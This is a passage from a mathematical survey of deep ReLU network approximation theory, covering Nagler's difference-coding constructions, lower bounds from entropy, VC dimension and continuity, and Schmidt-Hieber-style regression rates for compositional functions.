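This fails when β = 2, because the values need an accuracy of order K^(-2) but neighbouring values can differ by about K^(-1), which is K steps of that size. Nagler's new idea is to store second differences, which are much smaller for a smooth function.

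For f(x) = x³ on a grid with K = 10 and λ = 0.01, the table lists the values from x = 0 to x = 1 in steps of λ, rounded down, with their first and second differences.

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 | 100 |
| First difference | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 28 | |
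| Second difference | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | | |

On a finer grid with K = 100 and λ = 0.0001, the first differences grow to about 300, while the second differences stay below 10. The network can therefore store each second difference as one digit of a code, in a base that does not depend on K.

In general, Nagler uses differences of order h, where h is β rounded up. The rounded differences are whole numbers between −H and H, with H = 2^(h+2). Adding H makes them nonnegative, and a base of 2H + 2 leaves the highest digit unused, as base 3 did for binary digits. For β = 2, the base is 34.

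To recover the values, the network needs the first value a_1, the first difference Δa_1 and the stored second differences d_1, d_2, …. For h = 2, the discrete form of Taylor's formula, also known as the Taylor–Newton identity, is

a_k = a_1 + (k − 1) Δa_1 + Σ_{j=1..k−2} (k − j − 1) d_j.

In the example, the sixth value is 4·0 + 3·2 + 2·2 + 1·2 = 12, as in the table.

The factors k − j − 1 become large in a long sequence, and for larger h they grow like a power of its length. Applying the formula to a whole block of L log N values at once would therefore require weights that grow with L. Nagler avoids this by processing the block in L segments of q values each, where q is of order log N. For h = 2, the network carries the current value u_0 and the current first difference u_1 from one segment to the next. It reads q digits, computes the values in the segment and then updates

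u_0 → u_0 + q u_1 + Σ_{j=1..q−1} (q − j) d_j,

u_1 → u_1 + Σ_{j=1..q} d_j.

The coefficients are now at most q, which is only of order log N. A gate in each segment lets a value through only if the input x belongs to that segment, so the final output is the value from the segment containing x.

The same method works for the derivatives in the Taylor polynomials. A derivative of order r has smoothness only β − r, but a lower accuracy of K^(-(β−r)) is enough because the network multiplies the derivative by a monomial of size at most K^(-r). Differences of order h − r therefore suffice.

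### Several variables and cell boundaries

With several variables, the network has to arrange the grid points in a single sequence. Going row by row causes a problem at the end of each row, because the next value can be very different.

Reordering the grid points does not help. The values of f(x) = x_1 on the grid are multiples of 1/K, so the second differences are too. On a fine grid, they can therefore be of order K^(-2) only if they are 0. A sequence with zero second differences either is constant or never repeats a value. But x_1 is not constant and takes each of its values at K^(d−1) grid points, so no ordering gives second differences of order K^(-2).

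Nagler therefore leaves a gap after each row and fills it with values of a polynomial that joins the end of one row smoothly to the start of the next. This at most doubles the length of the sequence, which affects only the constants.

Another difficulty is that the decoder's output is meaningful only at grid points. The network first replaces x by a corner of its cell, using a staircase function for each coordinate. Since the staircase must be continuous, it has short ramps before the cell boundaries. If a coordinate falls on a ramp, the decoder receives a position between grid points and may return a badly wrong value. Averaging several outputs could still leave a large error, because one of them may be arbitrarily far off.

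Nagler's safer method takes the median of the network's outputs at 2d + 1 points that lie close together on a diagonal line. In each coordinate, at most one of these points falls on a ramp, so at most d of the outputs are unreliable. The other outputs, at least d + 1, are close to f(x), and the median must lie between two of them. For d = 8, this takes 17 copies of the network, while the method of Lu and colleagues, which treats one coordinate at a time, takes 3^8 = 6,561.

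### Compositions with Lipschitz components

Two published theorems extend results on dense networks to compositions whose components all have smoothness at least 1 and are therefore Lipschitz. Kohler and Langer's Theorem 3 has a wide version, which places the component networks of each level in parallel, and a deep version, which places all the component networks one after another, so their depths add up. In the deep version, additional units carry the original input and the finished results forward to the later networks that need them.

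For the eight-variable tree with β = 2 and Lipschitz constant 2, the wide version needs about 700 parameters per component, as counted earlier. The deep version needs about √700 ≈ 26 per component, or 185 for all seven, compared with 10^4 for a generic function of eight variables.

The composition also reduces the precision each weight needs. Each component takes about 700 bits to describe, so each of its 26 or so weights in the deep version needs about 26 bits instead of 10,000. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the constants, but it suggests that much of the impractical precision comes from the curse of dimensionality, not from depth alone.

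The other theorem, Nagler and Langer's Theorem 4.4, allows any combination of width and depth, with weights of order N and the additional depth factor in the table of results.

No published theorem carries Nagler's October bound over to compositions, but for a fixed composition with Lipschitz components it follows from the error recursion. We rescale each component to the unit cube and the Hölder ball of radius 1, apply his theorem to it and combine the clipped networks as before. The weights can stay at most 1, and the combined network has width of order N, depth of order L and an error of order

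(N²L² log N)^(-β/t),

where t and β belong to the component with the largest ratio t/β. The logarithmic improvement does not reduce the constants that come from the recursion.

### Analytic components

Width and depth no longer play equal roles if the target is analytic, meaning that its Taylor series at each point converges to the function near that point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic, but |x| is not. In *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, Lai, Sun and Wang (2026) study functions on [−1,1]^d that extend to bounded analytic functions on a fixed complex region around the cube. They approximate the function on the whole cube by polynomials whose degree increases with the size of the network, instead of using a separate Taylor polynomial in each small cell.

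The error is at most of order N^(-cL^τ), where c is a positive constant and τ depends on how fast the width N grows with the depth L. At constant width, τ is 1/(d + 2). If N grows slightly faster than L^d, τ rises to 1, but the depth then needs an extra factor of (log L)². Lai and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error cannot fall below a constant times N^(-2L).

Depth appears in the exponent of this lower bound, so it has a much larger effect than width. For width N = 100 and depth L = 10, N^(-2L) is 10^(-40). Doubling the width reduces it to about 10^(-46), and doubling the depth reduces it to 10^(-80).

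At constant width, an error of ε requires a depth of order (log(1/ε))^(d+2). This depth grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε as ε shrinks, but it may not be an improvement at moderate accuracies. With d = 8 and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 4.3 million, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. A deep network for smoothness 2 needs about 10,000 layers.

Lai and colleagues treat only single functions. Their analytic functions are Lipschitz on the cube, so the error recursion also applies to compositions of them. Combining the recursion with their result replaces d with the largest component dimension t. For the eight-variable tree with suitably rescaled analytic components, the exponent of log(1/ε) falls from 10 to 4.

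## The smallest network that can work

Each construction so far proves that a certain network size is enough. Lower bounds prove that smaller networks are not enough, but each bound depends on an assumption about the weights. The table lists four lower bounds for approximating every function of d variables in a Hölder ball of smoothness β to within ε. In each row, c is a positive constant, which can differ between rows.

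| Argument | Assumption about the networks | Condition for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Metric entropy | Fully connected, weights at most a fixed power of N | N²L² log N ≥ c ε^(-d/β) |
| VC dimension | Fixed architecture, weights of any size | S L log S ≥ c ε^(-d/β) |
| Continuous choice | Weights vary continuously with the target | S ≥ c ε^(-d/β) |
| Schmidt-Hieber's Lemma 1 | Sparse, weights at most 1 | S L log(1/ε) ≥ c ε^(-d/β) |

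These are worst-case bounds. The ball contains at least one function that needs a network of this size, but many others, such as linear functions, need only a few units.

### Comparing entropies

Suppose every target in the Hölder ball is within ε of some network in a class. If balls of radius ε cover the class, then balls of radius 3ε with the same centres cover the targets, because each target is within ε of a network and each network is within ε of a centre. The metric entropy of the class at scale ε is therefore at least that of the Hölder ball at scale 3ε, which is of order ε^(-d/β). Nagler uses this comparison to show that his construction is optimal.

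The other ingredient is the entropy of the networks. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, bound it by rounding the weights. Take networks of width N and depth L with weights up to B, where B is at least 1. Rounding every weight to b binary places changes the output by at most

L(N + 1)^L B^(L−1) 2^(-b)

anywhere on the cube. To keep this change below ε, b must be about L log₂((N + 1)B) + log₂(L/ε). Since there are on the order of N²L weights, the entropy is at most of order

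N²L² log(NB) + N²L log(1/ε).

Depth counts twice because a deeper network has more weights and also magnifies rounding errors more.

Ou and Bölcskei show that, for widths and depths of at least 60, the true entropy of the class is at least a constant fraction of the upper bound that rounding gives, so rounding is not a wasteful way to cover the class. They prove this by finding enough well-separated piecewise linear functions in the class.

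If the weights are at most a fixed power of N, log(NB) is of order log N. Comparing the two entropies then gives Nagler's lower bound: for some target in the ball, every such network has an error of at least

c (N²L² log N)^(-β/d).

The log(1/ε) term does not affect this result. If it is the larger of the two terms, ε^(-d/β) is at most of order N²L log(N²L), and therefore at most of order N²L² log N. His construction reaches the same error with weights of at most 1, so raising that limit to, say, N⁵ can improve only the constant.

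### Weights of any size

The entropy argument becomes weaker as the weights grow. With weights up to 2^L, the entropy bound rises to order N²L³ for large L. With no limit on the weights, the network can produce arbitrarily steep ramps from 0 to 1. Two steep ramps at different places differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite number of small balls can cover them all.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on the signs of the networks' outputs at finitely many points. A class of networks shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points positive or negative, some network in the class has an output whose sign matches the label at every point. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

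The argument for the entropy of the Hölder ball uses functions made of M bumps, each pointing up or down, where M is of order ε^(-d/β). Any network within ε of such a function has the same sign as the function at the centre of each bump. A class of networks that can approximate the whole Hölder ball to within ε therefore shatters the M centres.

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bound the number of points a network can shatter. For a fixed input, the output is a piecewise polynomial function of the weights, which limits how many sign patterns different weights can produce. For large m, a ReLU network with S parameters and L layers can produce at most (4emL)^(SL) sign patterns on m points. Shattering them requires all 2^m patterns, so m is at most of order S L log S.

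A sharper version of the bound replaces L with an average depth, which is close to 1 if most parameters are near the output and of order L if most are near the input. Parameters near the input can therefore add more to the VC dimension than those near the output. Bartlett and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight by building networks with most of their parameters near the input.

Approximating the Hölder ball thus requires S L log S to be at least of order ε^(-d/β). If the depth is only of order log(1/ε), S can't be much smaller than ε^(-d/β). At constant width, S and L are of the same order, so S can fall to about ε^(-d/(2β)). For d = 8, β = 2 and ε = 0.01, these two values are 10^8 and 10^4, the sizes of the widest and deepest networks in the earlier comparison. Yarotsky got the smaller exponent from an older bound by Goldberg and Jerrum, in which the VC dimension is at most of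 order S². *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the gap between the exponents to the advantage of very deep networks over shallow ones.

For a fully connected network, S is of order N²L, so the condition becomes N²L² log(NL) ≥ c ε^(-d/β). This has log(NL) where the entropy bound has log N. The two logarithms are of the same order as long as L is at most a fixed power of N, and in that range even weights of unlimited magnitude can't improve the rate. The case of constant width is also settled, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most of order S times the number of units, or N³L², which contains no logarithm.

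The question is still open for networks whose width grows, but so slowly that log L is much larger than log N. The uncertainty is small in practice, because at width 1,000 the depth would have to reach 10^27 before log(NL) was ten times log N. Bartlett and colleagues use bit extraction to build networks with a VC dimension of order S L log(S/L), which corresponds to N²L² log N. Bit extraction cannot give a larger VC dimension. Nagler points out that a matching upper bound would settle the question.

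The bump argument works only for uniform error, because a network could be wrong at every centre and still have a small average error. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) covers average errors with the pseudo-dimension, which compares the output at each point with a separate threshold instead of with zero. Treating the threshold as one more input with one more weight turns the pseudo-dimension into the VC dimension of a slightly larger network, so the VC bound still applies.

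### Weights that vary continuously

In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a stronger bound under a different assumption. Suppose a method assigns S numbers to each target and then builds an approximation from those numbers. If the numbers vary continuously with the target, the worst-case error is at least of order S^(-β/d). This holds however the method builds the approximation, so the bound covers networks of any depth, with any activation function and weights of any size.

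A short argument from topology explains the bound. Consider functions that are sums of S + 1 separate bumps, each as tall as the Hölder ball allows, which is of order S^(-β/d). Each bump is multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1, and at least one factor is 1 or −1. The possible lists of factors form the surface of a cube in S + 1 dimensions, which is a deformed sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of S numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. So if the S weights depend continuously on the function, some f has the same weights, and therefore the same network, as −f. Since f and −f differ somewhere by twice the height of a bump, the network's error for one of them is at least the height of a bump.

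This rules out tricks such as Mao and Xu's three-parameter formula, whose parameters can't vary continuously with the target f. It allows blended Taylor polynomials, whose coefficients vary continuously with f. Yarotsky's network of this kind is therefore optimal among continuous methods, apart from a logarithmic factor. The deep networks can use 10^4 parameters instead of 10^8 only because their stored codes can change discontinuously with f.

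The first gains from giving up continuity were much smaller. In the same 2017 paper, Yarotsky let the pattern of connections depend on the target. For a Lipschitz function of one variable, he interpolates between widely spaced points and adds the detail between them with small subnetworks, one for each possible shape. The connections determine which shape is used on each interval. This takes on the order of 1/(ε log(1/ε)) weights, while a continuous method needs at least on the order of 1/ε. Specifying one connection takes about log(1/ε) bits, so the total is again on the order of 1/ε bits.

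*Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) proves that choosing weights discontinuously gains at least a logarithmic factor for deep networks of fixed width. It also cites a result by Kainen and colleagues that the best choice of weights is generally discontinuous even with a single hidden layer. Continuity is therefore a real restriction, and a method that looks for the best weights may not satisfy it.

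### A size bound from statistics

Schmidt-Hieber derives his lower bound from the limits of learning. Lemma 1 of his paper concerns sparse networks with weights of at most 1, whose nonzero parameters may be anywhere. If

S ≤ c ε^(-d/β) / (L log(1/ε)),

then some function in the Hölder ball is at least ε away from every such network, whatever the widths of the layers.

The proof combines two facts about regression from n noisy observations. No method can guarantee an expected squared error smaller than a constant times n^(-2β/(2β+d)) for every function in the ball. On the other hand, the empirical risk minimiser over the sparse networks has an expected squared error of at most about

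4 · (largest approximation error)² + C S L log(nS)/n.

Schmidt-Hieber sets n to about ε^(-(2β+d)/β), which makes the unavoidable error of order ε². If S is below the stated limit, the second term is a small fraction of ε². The approximation error must then make up the rest, so it is at least of order ε. For d = 8, β = 2 and ε = 0.01, the hypothetical sample has 10^12 observations, and S L log(nS) must reach order 10^8.

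A network with depth of order log(1/ε) needs at least about ε^(-d/β)/log²(1/ε) parameters. Schmidt-Hieber's construction uses about ε^(-d/β) log(1/ε), which is larger by a factor of log³(1/ε), or about 98 for ε = 0.01 with natural logarithms.

The original lemma was stated for every Hölder radius K. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu corrected it to require that K be large enough for the statistical lower bound in the proof to apply, but this restriction comes from the method of proof. Schmidt-Hieber's paper also bounds the entropy of the sparse networks, which is at most of order S L log(1/ε) when S is at most a power of 1/ε. Comparing this bound directly with the entropy of the Hölder ball, without using data or noise, gives the same condition on S for every K, with c depending on K.

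### Do shallow networks fail on compositional functions?

Poggio and colleagues compare a network with one hidden layer to a deep network with the same tree structure as its target. For d inputs and smoothness β, with smooth activation functions, they give

- order ε^(-d/β) units for the shallow network,
- order (d − 1) ε^(-2/β) units for the deep network.

In the eight-variable example with β = 2 and ε = 0.01, the two sizes are 100 million and 700, ignoring the growth of errors through the tree. The corresponding result for ReLU networks and Lipschitz functions has exponents d and 2.

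The shallow count is the best possible for the class of all smooth functions of d variables, provided the weights vary continuously with the function being approximated. This follows from DeVore, Howard and Micchelli's bound. The deep count, however, applies only to tree functions. A lower bound for the larger class guarantees that some function in it is hard to approximate, but that function need not be a tree function. The hard functions in the topological argument are sums of about 10^8 bumps, each multiplied by an independent factor, and most such sums are not close to any tree function.

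Poggio and colleagues write that it "seems natural to assume" that exponential lower bounds also hold for shallow networks on compositional functions. Later summaries can omit that this is an assumption. Danhofer and colleagues state that a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(-d) parameters for a compositional target and that no better bound is possible. They attribute this to Poggio and colleagues, whose theorem does not prove it.

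A bound for a whole class of functions can also overstate the size needed for a single function in it. Poggio and colleagues give |x² − y²| as an example of a function for which a shallow network needs at least on the order of ε^(-2) parameters, while a network with two layers needs on the order of ε^(-1), but both counts are for whole classes. A deep ReLU network needs only on the order of log(1/ε) parameters for this function, since it can approximate the squares with that many and compute the absolute value with two units.

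Mhaskar and Poggio show that approximation rates can improve greatly when the weights need not be chosen continuously. For their binary tree with 1,024 inputs, the shallow network's rate improves from N^(-1/512) to about N^(-0.50), and the deep network's from N^(-1) to about N^(-1.25). Halving the shallow network's error bound then takes about four times as many units instead of 2^512 times. These are again upper bounds, and the shallow one holds only for functions that meet a demanding smoothness condition in all 1,024 variables, which a tree function need not satisfy. Mhaskar and Poggio only conjecture a matching lower bound for ReLU networks.

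Counting arguments can't settle whether shallow networks fail on tree functions. For a fixed number of inputs and Lipschitz components, the entropy of the tree functions is only of order ε^(-2/β). Comparing entropies therefore can't show that any kind of network needs more than this. A proof has to use some specific limitation of shallow networks, and several results do so for particular functions:

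- Yarotsky's bound for fixed depth covers every tree function that is twice continuously differentiable and not linear, but for one hidden layer it requires only order ε^(-1/2) units, with no d in the exponent.
- Telgarsky's sawtooth defeats shallow networks only as the number of composed tent maps grows, and in a compositional class with fixed q and K that number can't grow.
- Eldan and Shamir (2016), as Bartlett and colleagues summarise their result, found a function of d variables that a small network with two hidden layers can compute, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units in d to approximate it. The function is approximately radial, so it is close to a sum of squares followed by a function of one variable. But this outer function oscillates more as d grows and does not stay in a fixed Hölder ball.
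- For certain combinations of n spline wavelets, a single layer of sigmoidal units needs more than order n units, while a deep network with activation σ(x)² needs only order n. This is a proved gap, but the stated bound is not exponential.

Poggio and colleagues add their own theorem about compositions of a function of d variables with a function of one variable. Under this theorem, a shallow network with N units has a worst-case error of at least about 2^(-N/(d−1)), and a deep network has an error of at most order N^(-4/d). For d = 8 and N = 1,000, these bounds are about 10^(-43) and 0.03, ignoring constants. They allow the shallow network to be far more accurate than the deep one, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for depth. Poggio and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no formal proof that shallow networks fail on another of their examples, a polynomial raised to the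 power 1,024.

None of these results gives a lower bound of order ε^(-d/β) for shallow networks on tree functions with components from a fixed Hölder ball. Small deep networks for these functions exist, but it is unproved that shallow networks need to be exponentially larger.

### The hardest component

Lower bounds for a single Hölder ball also apply to a composition if we can isolate one component. In the eight-variable tree, let h_21 return its first input y_1 and let h_3 return its first input z_1. Then f = h_11(x_1, x_2). A class of networks that can approximate every tree function must therefore approximate every h_11 in its Hölder ball, so all four bounds apply with d = 2. To isolate h_3 instead, let every earlier function return its first input, which gives f = h_3(x_1, x_5).

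If some later functions have smoothness below 1, we can choose them to be powers such as the square root instead of identity functions. As in the earlier square-root example, these powers make small bumps in component i taller, and the number of bumps that the networks must distinguish is then of order ε^(-t_i/β_i*). The upper bound has the same exponent, so the level with the largest ratio t_i/β_i* determines both the minimum and the sufficient size, up to constants and the effects of depth and logarithms.

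Isolating a component requires a Hölder radius large enough to allow these simple functions. The earlier levels must also be able to pass on t_i independent variables, so Schmidt-Hieber assumes t_i ≤ min(d_0, …, d_(i−1)) in his statistical lower bound for compositions.

Without this condition, the exponent can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the first level turns a single input x into three numbers and the second level applies a function of three variables, with smoothness 2 throughout. The second level has exponent 3/2, which gives an estimate of 1,000 parameters for ε = 0.01. But the whole composition is a function of one variable with smoothness 2, for which about 10 are enough.

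The minimum size also grows with the number of components. If the upper functions of a balanced tree are sums, f is a sum of d/2 functions of separate pairs of inputs. We can choose bumps for each pair independently, which multiplies the number of sign patterns the network must distinguish and makes the lower bound d/2 times as large as for one component. For 1,024 inputs, β = 2 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 51,200 parameters, ignoring constants, logarithms and depth. The construction with Lipschitz constant 2 uses about 10^8 parameters by the same rough count. Both sizes have the same exponent of ε, but the lower bound grows in proportion to d and the construction in proportion to d², so the best possible dependence on the number of inputs lies between the two.

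## From approximation to prediction error: regression with compositional targets

An approximation theorem lets us choose the weights of a network with full knowledge of the target f. In regression, we have only n noisy observations of f and want a network that predicts well at new inputs. A larger class of networks can come closer to f but can also fit more of the noise, so each n has a best size.

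Schmidt-Hieber uses the standard regression model

Y_i = f(X_i) + ξ_i, for i = 1, …, n.

The inputs X_i are independent random points in [0,1]^d with a common distribution, and the ξ_i are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. From these pairs the learner computes an estimator f̂, here a ReLU network. Its prediction error is

R = E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²],

where X is a new input with the same distribution. R is an average squared error, so R = 0.01 means a typical error of about 0.1.

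### The oracle inequality

Suppose first that f̂ is the empirical risk minimiser, and let g be the network in the class that is closest to f. The training error of f̂ is at most that of g. Substituting Y_i = f(X_i) + ξ_i into both training errors and cancelling the terms ξ_i² gives

(1/n) Σ (f̂(X_i) − f(X_i))² ≤ (1/n) Σ (g(X_i) − f(X_i))² + (2/n) Σ ξ_i (f̂(X_i) − g(X_i)).

The first term on the right is the squared approximation error. The last term measures how closely the difference between the two networks matches the noise. If we replaced f̂ with a fixed network, any match would be due to chance. The average product of the difference and the noise would then have a standard deviation of D/√n, where D is the root mean square difference between the fixed network and g at the data points.

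But f̂ depends on the noise, so we have to allow for the worst case in the class. Suppose M small balls cover the class. The largest of M normal variables is typically about √(2 log M) standard deviations from 0, so the last term is at most about 2D√(2 log M/n). D is at most the error of f̂ plus the error of g, and solving the inequality for the error of f̂ leaves a term of order (log M)/n, where log M is the metric entropy of the class. A similar argument extends the bound from the data points to new inputs.

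For Schmidt-Hieber's sparse networks with balls of radius 1/n, the entropy is of order S L log n, as long as S is at most a power of n. Methods that stop short of the smallest training error need one more term,

Δ_n = E[(1/n) Σ (Y_i − f̂(X_i))² − min_g (1/n) Σ (Y_i − g(X_i))²],

where the minimum runs over all networks g in the class. This optimisation gap is 0 for the empirical risk minimiser. The result is the oracle inequality, so called because it compares f̂ with the network that someone who knew f would pick:

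R ≤ 4 · (smallest uniform distance from f to the class)² + 4Δ_n + C S L log(n)/n.

Schmidt-Hieber also proves a lower bound, R ≥ Δ_n/4 − C S L log(n)/n. So a method that leaves a large optimisation gap cannot predict well, however small the approximation error is. The bound does not determine how large the gap is for ordinary training.

The constants are again large. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the last term in the proof is about 72 times the entropy divided by n. For the network that approximates a two-variable function to within 0.01, with 68 layers and two million nonzero parameters, the entropy bound is about 2,100 per nonzero parameter. The inequality therefore guarantees R ≤ 0.01 only once n reaches about 3 × 10^13. Schmidt-Hieber suggests that large constants may be one reason why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples.

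### Balancing the two errors

For a single function of t variables with smoothness β, a network with S nonzero parameters has an approximation error of about S^(-β/t), ignoring constants and logarithms. The prediction error is then about

S^(-2β/t) + S/n.

The table shows the two terms for t = β = 2 and n = 1,000.

| S | Squared approximation error | S/n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
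| 3 | 0.111 | 0.003 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1001 |

A network with three parameters is too crude, and one with 100 fits too much noise. In general, the two terms are equal when

S = n^(t/(2β+t)), which gives R of order n^(-2β/(2β+t)).

The best number of parameters therefore grows more slowly than the sample size. With t = β = 2, it grows only tenfold when the sample grows a thousandfold.

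### The rate for compositions

A composition needs about ε^(-κ) parameters for accuracy ε, where κ is the largest of the ratios t_i/β_i* and β_i* is the effective smoothness at level i. The same balance then gives a prediction error of order n^(-2/(2+κ)). Schmidt-Hieber writes this rate as

φ_n = max_i n^(-2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

The level that determines the network size also determines how much data the learner needs. Theorem 1 of his paper makes this precise for sparse networks with weights of at most 1. It requires

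- an upper limit F on the networks' outputs, with F at least K and at least 1,
- a depth L between a certain multiple of log n and order nφ_n,
- a width of at least order nφ_n in every hidden layer,
- a number S of nonzero parameters of order nφ_n log n.

If Δ_n is at most of order φ_n L log² n, then R is at most of that order too. If Δ_n is larger, R equals Δ_n up to constant factors. The best choice of depth is of order log n, which gives

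R ≤ C φ_n log³ n.

The number of parameters, the depth and the entropy per parameter each contribute one logarithm. Under the depth condition in Schmidt-Hieber and Vu's correction, the eight-variable tree with smoothness 2 needs at least 6 log₂ n layers, or about 60 for n = 1,000.

The width has no upper limit. The learner can make every layer n units wide, so the network has far more weights than there are data points. But at most S of the weights can be nonzero, and S is smaller than n for large samples.

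### How many samples the tree needs

Every component in the eight-variable tree has two variables, so with smoothness 2 throughout, φ_n is n^(-2/3). The rate for a generic function of eight variables with the same smoothness is n^(-4/12) = n^(-1/3). Constants aside, a prediction error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 samples for the tree and a million for the generic function. An error of 0.0001 takes a million for the tree and 10^12 for the generic function.

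These counts don't include how errors grow through the composition. With Lipschitz constant 2, a balanced tree with d inputs needs about (d − 1)²/ε parameters for a uniform error of ε. For R = 0.01 we need ε = 0.1, and the sample size is the number of parameters divided by 0.01.

| Inputs d | Tree, from φ_n alone | Tree, with error growth | Generic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 10^6 |
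| 64 | 1,000 | 4.0 × 10^6 | 10^34 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 10^514 |

With eight inputs, error growth reduces the tree's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 20. With many inputs, the advantage remains enormous.

The logarithms matter at least as much. If we include the theorem's log³ n factor but still set the constant to 1, the tree needs about 8 × 10^8 samples instead of 1,000, and the generic function needs about 1.6 × 10^21 instead of a million. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms probably come from his proof, not from the problem itself.

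### A lower bound for every method

The minimax rate is the lowest worst-case prediction error that any method, neural network or not, can achieve over a class of targets. Schmidt-Hieber's Theorem 3 shows that for compositions this rate is at least of order φ_n.

The argument again uses bumps. Place a bump of width h in a component at level i, with height h^(β_i), and let the later functions be powers that turn this height into h^(β_i*). About n h^(t_i) of the data points fall inside the bump. Their combined evidence for its presence is of order

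n h^(t_i) · h^(2β_i*) = n h^(2β_i* + t_i),

because the noise has variance 1. If h = n^(-1/(2β_i* + t_i)), this number stays of order 1, and no method can reliably tell whether the bump is there. The cube has room for about h^(-t_i) such bumps. A method that is wrong about a fixed share of them has a squared error of order h^(2β_i*), which is exactly the contribution of level i to φ_n.

The theorem assumes that K is large enough and that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants. It also assumes that t_i ≤ min(d_0, …, d_(i−1)) for every level i, so no component has more variables than any earlier level can supply. The tree meets this condition, since every t_i is 2 and the relevant lengths are 8 and 4.

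Without the condition, φ_n can be slower than the rate a learner can achieve. In the earlier example, where a function of three variables combines three numbers computed from a single input, φ_n is n^(-4/7), but a learner can reach the one-variable rate n^(-4/5).

### Additive models and their relatives

Several models that statisticians had studied for decades are compositions of this kind. An additive model, for example, has the form f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d). Its one-variable functions have smoothness β, and addition is so smooth that it never determines the rate. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives the rate n^(-2β/(2β+1)), up to a factor of log³ n, and the exponent doesn't depend on d. For β = 2 the rate is n^(-4/5), so reaching R = 0.01 takes about 316 samples, ignoring constants and the log factor.

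A generalised additive model applies another unknown function h, the link function, to the sum. If h has smoothness γ, the rate is the slower of

n^(-2β min(γ,1)/(2β min(γ,1) + 1)) and n^(-2γ/(2γ+1)).

For β = 2 and γ = 1/2, these are n^(-2/3) and n^(-1/2), so the rough link function determines the rate. For β = γ = 1/2, they are n^(-1/3) and n^(-1/2). The inner functions are now harder to learn than the link function, even though all are equally smooth, because the link function magnifies errors in estimating them.

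Schmidt-Hieber's third example is a sum of a fixed number of products f_1(x_1) · … · f_d(x_d), each with its own one-variable functions. The rate is again n^(-2β/(2β+1)). A classical series estimator also sums such products, but the statistician has to choose the factors in advance, whereas a network can learn them from the data.

Specialised methods can reach these rates too. Schmidt-Hieber cites an earlier result with the rate n^(-2β/(2β+1)) for generalised additive models in which β = γ is a whole number of at least 2. Sparse networks differ in that one class works for all of these models, provided S has the right order.

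### Dense networks and smaller logarithms

Kohler and Langer show that fully connected networks achieve the rate φ_n, up to logarithmic factors, if every component has smoothness at least 1. Their deep, narrow networks have far fewer parameters than the wide ones but do not need less data. This is because the estimation error depends on the entropy of the network class, which is about the same for both at a given accuracy.

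Later work has reduced the logarithmic factors, which can be decisive at realistic sample sizes. Nagler and Langer compare two bounds for a single function with β = 1 and d = 10. Earlier results for fully connected networks have a rate of n^(-1/6) (log n)⁴ or worse. This expression increases until n is about 2.6 × 10^10, where it is about 6,000, and it falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10^49. Their own bound is of order

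((log n)/n)^(2β/(2β+d)),

which is ((log n)/n)^(1/6) in this example and decreases from n = 3 onwards.

For compositions, Nagler and Langer obtain the same formula, with β and the dimension taken from the hardest component. That dimension can be the intrinsic dimension of the component's inputs. In the earlier example of 50 features on a three-dimensional set, the rate is n^(-4/7) rather than n^(-4/54), up to logarithmic factors. Reaching R = 0.01 then takes about 3,000 samples instead of 10^27.

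Nagler removes all logarithms from the error bound for a single Hölder function. With his October 2026 networks, the prediction error is at most of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)) for any distribution of inputs on the cube. The estimator's training error only has to be within n^(-2β/(2β+d)) of the minimum. Earlier results without logarithms covered only Lipschitz functions of one variable, or functions of smoothness up to 1 with a specially designed activation function instead of the ReLU.

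Nagler's proof inserts the approximation error and the entropy into an oracle inequality. For a fixed composition of Lipschitz components, both have the same form as for a single function, with t in place of d. The same argument therefore gives the rate φ_n without logarithmic factors, although Nagler states the result only for single functions.

### Unknown smoothness and other kinds of noise

To choose S of order nφ_n log n, a learner has to know φ_n, and therefore how smooth the components are and how many variables they have. Dense networks have the same problem, because their best width and depth also depend on the unknown smoothness.

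Ohn and Kim (2020), in *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality*, replace the limit on S with a penalty. Their estimator minimises

(1/n) Σ (Y_i − g(X_i))² + λ Σ_j min(|θ_j|/τ, 1),

where the θ_j are the weights and biases of the network g. A parameter larger than τ in absolute value costs λ regardless of its size, and a smaller one costs proportionally less. They set λ to order log⁵(n)/n and τ to at most e^(-A log² n) for a large constant A. Neither depends on f.

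Ohn and Kim prove that the prediction error is at most twice the smallest value of

(squared distance from g to f) + λ · (penalty count of g)

over all networks g in a large class, apart from a small remainder. Since the class contains networks of every relevant size, the minimum automatically balances approximation against estimation. For compositions, the rate is φ_n log⁶ n, three logarithms more than with the right S. Such an estimator is called adaptive.

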